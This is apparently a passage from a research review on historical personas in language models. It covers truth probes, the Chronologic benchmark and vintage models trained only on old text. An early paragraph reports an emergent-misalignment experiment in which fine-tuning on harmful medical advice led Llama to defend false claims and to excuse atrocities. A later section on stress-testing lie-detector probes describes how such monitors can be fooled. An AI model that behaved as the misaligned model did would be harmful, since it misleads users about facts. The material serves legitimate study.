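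Character training also affected modern knowledge. The Llama personas denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the untouched model, and the probe's truth scores fell for true claims that the person's era had rejected. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning had no clear effect of that kind. But character-trained personas were also firmer about falsehoods that the person would have *rejected*, defending them 13.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

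To show what a larger internal change looks like, the researchers trained Llama on harmful medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities then moved +0.28 towards "true" on the probe, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. The probe can therefore register a larger shift than any persona produced, though the comparison is rough because the statements were different. The model also often defended false versions of ordinary facts, even though the probe hardly moved on those, so defending a claim when challenged isn't enough to show that a model represents it as true.

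### What the probe may be measuring instead

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Its training statements were simple facts, and a plausible piece of superseded science is a different sort of falsehood from putting a city in the wrong country. Fine-tuning raised the score of Llama's believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38, more than a third of the way to "true", before the model played any role.

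Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant check on such probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from personas that contradict established facts. Five of the 15 personas are historical: a Ptolemaic astronomer, a medieval physician, a Victorian who blames disease on foul air, a phrenologist and a chemist who believes in phlogiston. They then measured the probability that an existing probe scores a random factually correct answer above a random false one from a persona, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

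The probe most like Sturgeon's scored 0.628 on Llama 3.3 70B. Each answer kept the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score well just by detecting the persona. With both answers under the persona's prompt, the score was 0.607. Other probes depended far more on the prompt. One reads the model's activations at its reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", and its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

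Von Klinski and colleagues then looked for what the probes were tracking instead of truth. In one test, the system prompt required an answer in square brackets and the user asked for 7 + 6. The model's reply was either the correct number in round brackets or a wrong number in square ones. The Sturgeon-like probe scored 0.070, meaning it rated the wrong answer in the required format higher about 93% of the time. In another test, a character called Nora privately believed that 7 × 6 is 13, and the probe scored only 0.621. It scored 0.982 when the conversation had made false answers more likely than true ones, which eases one form of the worry that the probes track likelihood rather than truth.

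Some of these failures don't weaken the finding that role-play is shallow. A probe that couldn't separate truth from obedience, or from the character's beliefs, should have shown a large shift when Llama played Darwin, because the role calls for Darwin's errors, but the shift was +0.05. The same flaw could more easily have inflated the result for character training. Sturgeon's statements also appeared in the user's turn, where the model isn't obeying anyone by stating them, and rescoring them in the model's own turn made no significant difference.

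A probe that barely works could also miss a real change, and how well a probe works depends partly on which layer it reads. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on plain text still worked inside a chat. On Llama, it scored 0.92 on the same kind of measure at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The similar probe in the lie-detector study read layer 18, which may be why it did so badly. Sturgeon's results at layer 56 are therefore more trustworthy than those at layer 30, which include the +0.124 for character training, the falls of 0.91 and 1.88 under prompting, and the comparison of different people's biographical facts.

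The best support for the main conclusion comes from a better probe, which von Klinski and colleagues trained partly on questions where obeying the system prompt meant giving the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both the modern answer and the persona's appeared under the persona's prompt, so Llama's activations still distinguish the two while it plays a phrenologist. That information is available as the model generates what it says next, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

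### Whose beliefs are on the list?

Even a perfect probe would need the right list of beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Sturgeon's statements and Claude Opus 4.7 audited them, so the Darwin list is a modern model's account of what Darwin believed. The instructions for writing his list, which used a template common to all the personas, gave phlogiston as an example of a suitable superseded theory. A historian would have removed it from the instructions, because most chemists had given up phlogiston before Darwin was born. The published example doesn't show whether phlogiston ended up on his list.

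The general half of each list has a deeper problem because the paper defines believed falsehoods as ones that the persona "or their contemporaries" would probably have endorsed. Darwin and Kelvin were contemporaries, but they disagreed about the age of the Earth. A list of common errors from 1882 would barely distinguish them, and a persona could do well on it by holding typical Victorian beliefs rather than those of a particular scientist.

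### Period personas that nobody asked for

A model can even take on a generally Victorian character by accident. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. They found more than 500 such sets for each of eight target behaviours, one of which was a nineteenth-century persona.

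To test for the persona, each newly trained model answered 81 questions without being given a role. Some asked directly for the year, and others asked how people get their news, what causes disease, whether the continents drift and how old the Earth is. An answer got full marks if it clearly came from someone living in the 1800s, and half marks if it came from another past era. Before training, the small model used in the search, Qwen3-1.7B, scored zero. Of the training sets that induced the persona, 85% also had a detectable effect on all five of the other models tested.

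The effect was usually faint. A training set could qualify if three of the 81 answers had some period flavour, and nineteenth-century behaviour was among the three hardest to produce with innocent-looking data. The side effects also didn't always recur. When Ye and colleagues retrained models on a sample of sets from an expanded collection covering 18 behaviours, about a third of the sets no longer met that collection's stricter standard.

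The scoring rewards answers that fit the period, whether or not they fit the person, so Kelvin's 98 million years and Lyell's endless past could both earn full marks on the age of the Earth. The study also didn't probe whether these models represented period beliefs as true. It does show that a model can pick up some of a period's manner from training data that never mentions the period, so a persona fine-tuned on Kelvin's papers could sound more Victorian without having learned much about Kelvin.

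### Reproducing a stubborn scientist

Perry gave Kelvin a mathematical objection, and Kelvin responded with measurements of hot rock. The users in Sturgeon's challenge test gave no argument, only the news that many experts disagreed, and the fine-tuned Llama personas clearly defended their period's errors about one time in seven. On these results, a fine-tuned Kelvin would probably not defend its view against a single sceptical remark, let alone Perry's objection. But nobody has put a Kelvin persona through this test, and the rates varied a good deal between personas. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may be firmer.

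Which beliefs a persona gives up is more revealing than how many. If a Kelvin persona behaved like the average fine-tuned persona, it would usually stand by his claim that the Earth is losing heat and usually fail to defend his claim that heat crosses the solid interior only by conduction. The real Kelvin was confident of both. The persona's confidence would instead match what later science found, and a reader of the transcript would see no anachronistic words that revealed the problem.

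The reasoning test suggests a similar problem even when nobody challenges the persona. Fine-tuned Llama personas reasoned from a stated period belief in only about a third of cases. If a Kelvin persona said that heat moves only by conduction but dropped that assumption in its next answer, it would not use a new underground temperature to reach the age of the Earth that Kelvin's equations give.

One possible remedy is to tell the model to be stubborn. Von Klinski and colleagues used system prompts such as "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer", but each conversation had only one question, so they didn't test whether the model would stay dogmatic. Stubbornness would also be wrong for many scientists. Lister gave up the carbolic spray but kept his commitment to antiseptic surgery, so a persona of him in 1890 that defended everything would be as unfaithful as one that conceded everything.

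## Writers of 1831 to 1930: measuring anachronism and caricature

Sturgeon and colleagues used a list written by a modern model to check whether a Darwin persona held Darwin's beliefs. Researchers can instead take their ground truth from old books, by asking a model to write a replacement for a real passage and comparing the two. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) did this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, using books published between 1905 and 1914. They hoped that historians might one day run experiments on such models, for instance by training one with the period's "New Woman" novels and one without, then comparing the attitudes to marriage in their output. Such experiments would only work if the models avoided anachronism.

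### Prompting and fine-tuning

The team gave GPT-4o a paragraph from a book, told it the year of publication and asked it to continue in the same style. They trained a small classifier on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was written. Its estimates for the real continuations peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's peaked in the twenty-first. The team compared the two sets of dates using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 when they gave GPT-4o one period passage and 0.350 when they gave it twenty, so extra examples didn't help.

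One passage from a 1913 book broke off just before a discussion of "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images under varying light conditions". Given the same passage, GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, wrote about collodion paper and gelatine plates. It warned that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least", which sounds right for the period but makes no sense. GPT-1914's divergence from the real books was 0.006.

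Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. After training on about 2,000 period passages and their continuations, GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of 0.002, as good as GPT-1914's. But the classifier had learned only to date prose, so it could easily miss a modern idea in an old-fashioned sentence.

For a harder test, the team chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. In one, the writer blamed a fungus for beri-beri, a disease that doctors now attribute to poor diet. In another, from 1913, the writer imagined a sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air. The team wrote a question to fit each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the pairs at a time, and had it answer the remaining questions.

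Three experts judged whether each machine answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. They found the work difficult, often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and struggled with questions such as how ethnocentric a writer of the time should sound. They didn't rate the real passages, so there is no score for genuine writing to compare with the 80%.

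The team therefore ran a second test much like the Dennett quiz. New experts saw the real passage among three machine answers and tried to pick it out. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Of the choices that went to either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, about 65% went to the real passage. Fine-tuning, which cost $29.50, closed much of the gap, but readers could still see a difference.

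Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that simulating the past reliably may require a model trained on texts from the period. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) supports this, reporting that models trained from scratch respected the boundaries between periods better than fine-tuned ones. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) suggests that some historical simulations may need such training.

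### What makes an imitation a caricature

A persona can avoid every anachronism and still be a poor likeness, as when a Victorian persona brings up propriety in every answer. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) set out to measure this fault in *CoMPosT*. They adopted Perkins's 1975 definition, which requires a caricature to be recognisable as its subject (*individuation*) and to overstate the traits that make it recognisable (*exaggeration*).

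The test for individuation used 100 online comments that GPT-4 wrote on a topic as a particular persona, such as "a conservative", and 100 that it wrote on the same topic as "a person". A classifier then predicted which set each comment came from. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the persona made no detectable difference, and so couldn't be a caricature.

To measure exaggeration, they also had GPT-4 write as the persona with no topic at all. The words that distinguish these texts from an ordinary person's comments on the topic define an axis, with the persona's typical concerns at one end and the topic at the other. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how closely it aligns with the axis. If *c* is the average alignment, then

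exaggeration = [c(persona on topic) − c(person on topic)] / [c(persona, no topic) − c(person on topic)]

A score of 0 means the persona kept to the topic as well as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it wrote as though it had no assigned topic.

GPT-4's personas were all distinguishable from "a person". In the online comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated. When asked about computers and electronics, for instance, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about identity. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions. The measure misses some stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored fairly low, even though it wrote enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner in one comment with no set topic.

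The comparison is also with GPT-4's idea of an ordinary person, not with real people. A scientist who really did turn every conversation to his favourite subject would therefore score as a caricature. To show that a trait is exaggerated, an evaluator has to know how strong it was in the original person.

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from the answers that real Americans gave to a 2020 election survey, then asked the personas how warmly they felt towards each party. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between a persona's ratings of its own party and the other party was 15 points wider than in the survey. Deleting statements such as "You love Democrats" from the prompt reduced the gap to the survey's level.

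They suggest this happens because a survey records where people stand on a subject but not how much they care about it, and a system prompt then turns every answer into a standing instruction. The same could happen to a historical persona. DaCosta's prompt mentioned Lister's Quaker upbringing but didn't include how rarely it came up when the real Lister discussed dressings.

### How Chronologic sets its questions

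Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) released *Chronologic*, a much larger test of whether models can write like people of a given time and place, in September. The answers to its 866 questions come almost entirely from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels, and some were printed in Bombay, Peking and Tokyo.

The team rejected well-known authors because a model might have memorised their books. As a check, they hid obscure names in 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in. The models failed in all 240 attempts.

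In 359 of the questions, the model fills a gap in a passage. In another 273, it writes something new, such as a magazine's answer to a religious question or a line of dialogue for a character. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, and include some that a writer of the time couldn't have answered.

Each question includes a context that identifies the supposed writer. One introduces Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist who published a history of education under the East India Company in 1922. The model has to say, as Basu might have, how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay with the decisive influence.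 A test of the knowledge boundary would accept that answer because it contains nothing anachronistic, but *Chronologic* is designed to mark it wrong because it expresses the view that Basu was disputing.

### Two classifiers for style

A modern answer can differ from an old one in ways that readers barely notice. An 1888 medical textbook explains circulation this way: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model wrote that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Every word of the modern version existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrase also changes the explanation, because it leaves room for other causes, while "the real cause" allows only one.

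Underwood and colleagues didn't expect people or general-purpose models to catch such differences reliably, so they trained two classifiers. The first, trained on 66,000 passages written between 1700 and the 2020s, estimates when a passage was written. Its typical error is about 17 years even on real prose, so the team compares its error on each machine answer with its errors on real passages of similar date and length, and records the answer's percentile among them.

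If the model's answers were indistinguishable from period prose, these percentiles would spread evenly between 0 and 1. The team measures the distance *W* between the actual spread and an even one. Samples of real prose also fall slightly short of evenness, by an average of W₀, and the largest possible distance is 0.5. The score for *date fidelity* is

f = 100 × [1 − (W − W₀)/(0.5 − W₀)]

with any *W* smaller than W₀ counted as perfect. A score near 100 therefore means that the classifier misdates the model's answers about as often, and as badly, as it misdates real ones.

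The second classifier estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage, and the team converts its estimates into a *human authenticity* score in much the same way. The classifier was right about 88% of the time on new passages. The team advises against giving this score much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily.

### Ranking answers by paired comparison

Neither classifier measures whether Basu would have agreed with an answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, a model judge compares the answer with the real one and passes any answer that is at least as good. The other 346, including all those that require new writing, need finer grading. For these, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares two answers at a time and picks the one that better fits the context. It uses a list of reasons for rejecting answers and judges every pair in both orders.

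A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each answer a strength θ, so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The software finds the strengths that best explain the results, under a prior assumption that extreme strengths are unlikely. Without that assumption, the estimated strength of an answer that won every comparison would be infinite.

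One question concerns J. G. Barnard, a US Army engineer who wrote about coastal defences in 1861. He asked whether guns with rifled barrels, then fairly new, would replace all smooth-bore guns. The ranking below includes an answer from GPT-4o, which was being tested.

| Answer | Strength θ | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Barnard, first passage | +4.33 | None |
| Barnard, second passage | +1.40 | None |
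| Claude Opus 5 | +1.34 | Condenses his whole argument too neatly |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 | Too confident that rifled guns will win |
| GPT-4o | −1.65 | Not recorded |
| A text from 1873 | −2.33 | British terms; takes later guns for granted |
| A text from 1864 | −3.12 | About attacking earthworks, not stopping ships |

By the formula, Barnard's second passage would beat Gemini's answer about 95% of the time, but Claude's only about 51% of the time. The two genuine nineteenth-century texts by other writers rank below all the machine answers because they take the wrong point of view.

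GPT-4o's answer lost to Claude's and Gemini's in both orders and beat the two period texts. It ended by saying that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Underwood and colleagues think this phrase probably counted against it, because it implies knowledge of what happened later. A Kelvin persona that expected someone to find a new source of heat would make the same mistake.

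The last step converts strength into a score. If Δ is the difference between an answer's strength and the average strength of the real answers, the score is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bΔ)))

The team set *a* at about 2.20 so that an answer as strong as the average real one scores 0.90. GPT-4o's answer was 4.5 below Barnard's average and scored 0.159, which implies that *b* is about 0.86. With these values, Claude's answer would score about 0.71 and Barnard's own second passage about 0.72. Real answers vary widely, so an answer that scores below 0.90 isn't necessarily a bad imitation. The order of the answers is more reliable than the distances between them, which depend partly on what the team assumed in advance about extreme strengths.

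To check the ranking, six people judged 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with one another 67% of the time and with the ranking 69% of the time. The ranking is therefore about as good as a human reader, but human readers don't agree very well on this task.

### The scores

| Model | Filling gaps | New writing | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
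| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

The 2025 finding that prompting doesn't work now seems specific to GPT-4o. With only a prompt, GPT-6 Astra matches the style of a requested date almost as well as real prose does. The paper says that the classifier usually dates the model's answers to within four years of the target, but this seems to overstate the result. The 4.0-year figure is an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the classifier is much less precise on any single passage.

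New writing remains the hardest task. GPT-5.6 scores highest at 71.7, effectively tied with GPT-6 Astra at 71.4 and below the 90 assigned to real answers. The team calculates that when two models are 10 points apart, readers will prefer the better one's answer about 55% of the time. If the same rule applied to real answers, readers would prefer them to GPT-5.6's about 59% of the time. This rough extrapolation suggests that readers would often fail to notice the difference in a single short answer.

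GPT-6 Astra's score of 23.7 for human authenticity means its prose is still easy to recognise as a machine's, not that it is too modern. Talkie-1930, trained only on text up to 1930, has hardly any modern prose to imitate, yet it scores just 32.1. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples raised its score from 11.9 to 88.4 but made it much worse at filling gaps. An evaluator who judged only style would prefer the fine-tuned model to GPT-6 Astra, even though the fine-tuned model was much weaker on every measure of content.

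Talkie's date fidelity was lower than that of the best commercial models, perhaps because the model has no fixed date. Training a model only on old books doesn't teach it to distinguish 1850 from 1910. The historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura) that the median answer was around 1860.

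Talkie did better on another version of the test, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the real answer and the wrong ones. The team ran it only on open models because it requires access to those probabilities. The base version of Talkie, before any chat training, rated the real text more probable than the wrong answers in 39.5% of the gap-filling questions. Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger modern model, did so in only 10.8%, apparently because it rated modern phrasing as more likely than authentic phrasing. Underwood and colleagues argue that such probabilities matter more for research, since a historian could use them to estimate how ordinary a remark was in 1880, while a chatbot only has to produce one suitable answer. Talkie is also far smaller than the commercial models, so the comparison in the table doesn't show that period training makes a model a worse writer.

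### Shuffled contexts and rejected answers

To test whether the contexts mattered, the team shuffled them so that GPT-5.4 answered each question from the wrong point of view. Its score for new writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its other two content scores fell by 6 or 7 points. The model was therefore using the contexts. But it kept about four fifths of its score for new writing with the wrong context, so much of that score must reflect the question and general competence in old prose. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they gave Llama other people's biographies.

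Models can often identify their own failures. The team showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5, each beside the real answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They might have been detecting machine prose rather than a poor fit with the period, but either ability would help a model revise a draft.

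In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 was given four sentences about sleeves, supposedly from American ladies' magazines of the 1870s, and correctly picked out the two that were fake. One was a machine-written description of a walking dress. Claude objected that it mentioned no fabric or type of sleeve, whereas a real fashion writer had to tell readers what to ask for in a shop. An evaluator could look for the same weakness in a scientist persona that talks about measurement without mentioning an instrument.

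### Thees, thous and piety

When the team read the answers themselves, they found that the models tended to exaggerate the differences between old prose and modern norms. The models added "thees" and "thous" to dialogue for nineteenth-century novels where they didn't suit the setting. The team calls this "Wardour Street" colouring, after an old term for sham-antique prose. The models also sometimes made female characters excessively pious.

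These faults fit Perkins's definition, because real novels of the period contain pious women and the occasional "thee". But they are observations from reading, and *Chronologic* has no separate score for caricature. Its date score may not reveal caricature either, since a character can be too pious without sounding as if she belongs to another decade.

Unlike *CoMPosT*, the benchmark includes authentic text for comparison. Researchers could count how often "thee" or a mention of God appears in the machine dialogue and in the original dialogue it replaces. The ratio would measure how much the model exaggerates these features.

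### Are famous people easier to imitate or to caricature?

*Chronologic* can't show whether Kelvin would be harder to play than Barnard, because it leaves out famous authors and has models write as types of writer. Some contexts do name the author, as with Basu, but the names are so obscure that they probably give a model little information. An answer succeeds if it suits somebody in that position. Kelvin and any other Scottish physicist of 1862 would get almost the same context, so the benchmark would be poor at distinguishing a faithful imitation of Kelvin from a plausible imitation of a colleague.

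There is some evidence that a character's fame helps models play the role. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the names of well-known fictional characters with a placeholder but kept the descriptions. GPT-4o's average score for staying true to the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by less, and Llama 3.1 405B's hardly changed. The true effect may be larger, because Peng and Chen hid only the character's own name, and a model can still recognize Harry Potter from a profile that mentions Ron and Hermione. *ACTOR* (2026) also reports that supplying book titles and character names raised accuracy for every model tested.

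A name is not enough for a good imitation, though. Chakrabarty's prompted models presumably knew a great deal about Margaret Atwood, but trained readers still strongly preferred the human imitators. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the success of imitations after fine-tuning had almost no relation to how much the author had written. According to the companion study *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), all 30 authors used for fine-tuning were living and well known, so neither study shows how well models would imitate an obscure writer.

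Fame could also encourage caricature. A model's training data includes Kelvin's papers alongside many accounts of what made him remarkable, and those accounts dwell on his most distinctive traits. This argument resembles Thomas's about Hamilton and the musical, and is equally untested. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that a name like "Ms. Garcia" produced fewer stereotypes than a label like "a Hispanic woman". That finding may not apply to famous names, because an ordinary surname gives a model little information about a person, while Darwin has been the subject of a century and a half of commentary.

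Readers may not penalise the exaggeration. In their study of *Question Time*, Herbold and colleagues found no notable relation between how authentic people thought an imitation was and how closely its content matched what the panellist had said. An imitation that exaggerated a panellist's best-known opinions could well have seemed more authentic than a more accurate one.

Breen calls chatting with Abraham Lincoln "a ruse", because a modern chatbot told to play him remains a modern chatbot "underneath the top hat". He sees more promise in personas built from the records of ordinary people, and in using models to explore a famous thinker's concepts and authorities without pretending to reproduce the thinker's mind. His objection is strongest for private feelings, which the published record may not contain, and weaker for Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, because Kelvin published the calculation.

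On this evidence, a famous name probably makes a persona easier to recognise and somewhat better informed, but may also make it more exaggerated, particularly on general questions. For example, a persona of Kelvin has more room to exaggerate when asked for his philosophy of science than when asked how the conductivity of trachyte would change his estimate. Nobody seems to have measured both effects on the same historical person. Researchers could put identical questions to personas of Kelvin and a little-known colleague, then compare how often each persona brings up the man's favourite subjects with how often he did so in his unpublished letters.

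## Models trained only on old text, and the test of rediscovering relativity

An ordinary chatbot playing Kelvin has to keep a century and a half of later physics out of its answers, and the fine-tuned Llama personas did this badly once someone asked a follow-up question. A model trained only on text from Kelvin's period never learned that physics, so it can't switch to reasoning like a modern specialist when the questions get hard.

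Social scientists want models trained only on old text for forecasting tests on past events, because a model trained on later text may remember the outcome instead of predicting it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem lookahead bias.

### Two models and their libraries

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the larger of the two models most relevant here. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The reason for the cutoff is legal rather than historical, since works published through the end of 1930 are now out of copyright in the United States.

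TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text up to 1913, the last full year before the First World War. Its corpus is much smaller, at 54 billion tokens, so training passed over it about 2.6 times. Nearly 98% of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library. Royal Society papers make up 0.13%, which matters when people ask such models to do physics.

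All this text began on paper, and software had to transcribe it from scans. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. A simple automatic clean-up raised that to 70%. Newer transcription software built on AI models makes fewer mistakes, but the team found that it tends to insert modern facts into old pages. Using it to get cleaner text may therefore increase the leakage of modern knowledge into the training data.

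### Learning to hold a conversation

Developers normally fine-tune a model on conversations written by people or by a stronger model so that it answers questions instead of just continuing documents. Those conversations would introduce modern ideas and language to a model trained only on old text.

Levine and colleagues took old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and letter-writing guides, turned them into pairs of requests and replies, and fine-tuned Talkie on the pairs. The next two stages used modern models. First, Talkie wrote several answers to each of a set of new requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training made the preferred kind of answer more likely. The judge's average mark for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Talkie was then fine-tuned on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and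 colleagues accept that this shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and report that a smaller version spoke in listicles after the process.

Luo and colleagues were stricter. They built each answer from a passage published before 1913, and a program checked its words. If V(p) is the set of words in passage *p* and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", every word of the answer had to belong to

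V(p) ∪ A

apart from small corrections for spelling and scanning errors. Any number in the answer had to appear in the passage too. This is a much tighter rule than banning words that didn't exist yet. The phrase "primary driver", which gave away a modern account of the circulation, would have passed a check against an 1888 dictionary, but it would fail this one unless the passage happened to contain both words.

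A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and human reviewers checked them for later knowledge. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions, which gave them 287,860 question-answer pairs after a model judge removed the incoherent ones. Modern ideas of a good question and a sensible reply therefore influenced which old sentences the model learned to give as answers. That influence seems fairly small compared with the effect of having Claude grade all of Talkie's responses.

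### Measuring leaks by surprise and by recall

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but one of their own examples contradicts this. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who won his first presidential election in 1932, and listed three of his laws. It put two of them in 1935 that Congress had passed in 1933, so the knowledge had arrived in a slightly garbled form. (The report's text attributes this knowledge to an earlier model with 7 billion parameters and a caption attributes it to the 13-billion one. It makes little difference, because the larger model also knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany.)

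To look for such leaks systematically, Luo and colleagues assembled HISTORY-EVENT, a list of 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They used it in two ways. One measures how surprised a model is by a description of the event and its year. If the model gives that text a probability *p* and the text is *n* bytes long (a byte is roughly a letter), the surprise in bits per byte is

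−ln p / (n ln 2)

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits of surprise per letter on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. With that difference, the model gives a 50-letter description of a later event a probability about 360,000 times lower than one of an earlier event. Surprise also rose around the cutoff for the other period-trained models, but it stayed roughly flat across the centuries for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

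This is good evidence that the cutoffs are broadly real, but it can't rule out individual leaks. An average over hundreds of events will hardly change if text about five of them leaked into the training data. The measure also mixes the effects of unfamiliar events and unfamiliar language. A model with a 1913 cutoff would assign low probability to a description that mentions television, or just contains the digits 1987, even if its training data had leaked the event.

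In the other test, Luo and colleagues asked each period-trained model directly what an event was and when it happened. They removed descriptions that contained a year, then kept the 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could explain and date correctly. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict mark requires the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed mark requires only the detail.

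| Model (chat version where one exists) | Cutoff | Earlier events: strict | Earlier events: relaxed | Later events: strict | Later events: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

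The last two columns are less reassuring when read beside the others. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced no information about later events, but hardly any about earlier ones either. TypewriterLM gave some correct detail for only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff. If leaked events are about as hard to recall as legitimate ones, its 0.6% would mean that roughly 3% of later events had reached the model, and Talkie's 0.9% would mean nearly 2%. These figures are rough, because a few of the relaxed passes may be lucky guesses and a leaked event may appear in only one document.

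A single round of questions can also miss leaks. Talkie has no strict leaks in the table, but in an earlier run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to likely sources. One leak was the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and the other, found in an earlier version of the model, was the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Library catalogues often date a series by its first volume, so later volumes had passed the filter. Scientific journals are also series, and a stray volume from the 1920s could add relativity to the training data without changing any of the model's answers about wars and treaties. A low score on HISTORY-EVENT is therefore weak evidence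 that a model is free enough of later text for a test in physics.

### What the model loses

ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school exams, is the usual test for comparing small models on science. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Base model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
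| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but does only slightly better, and Qwen3 clearly outperforms Talkie at less than a third of its size. On the harder questions, TypewriterLM scores barely above chance and GPT-1900 scores no better than chance.

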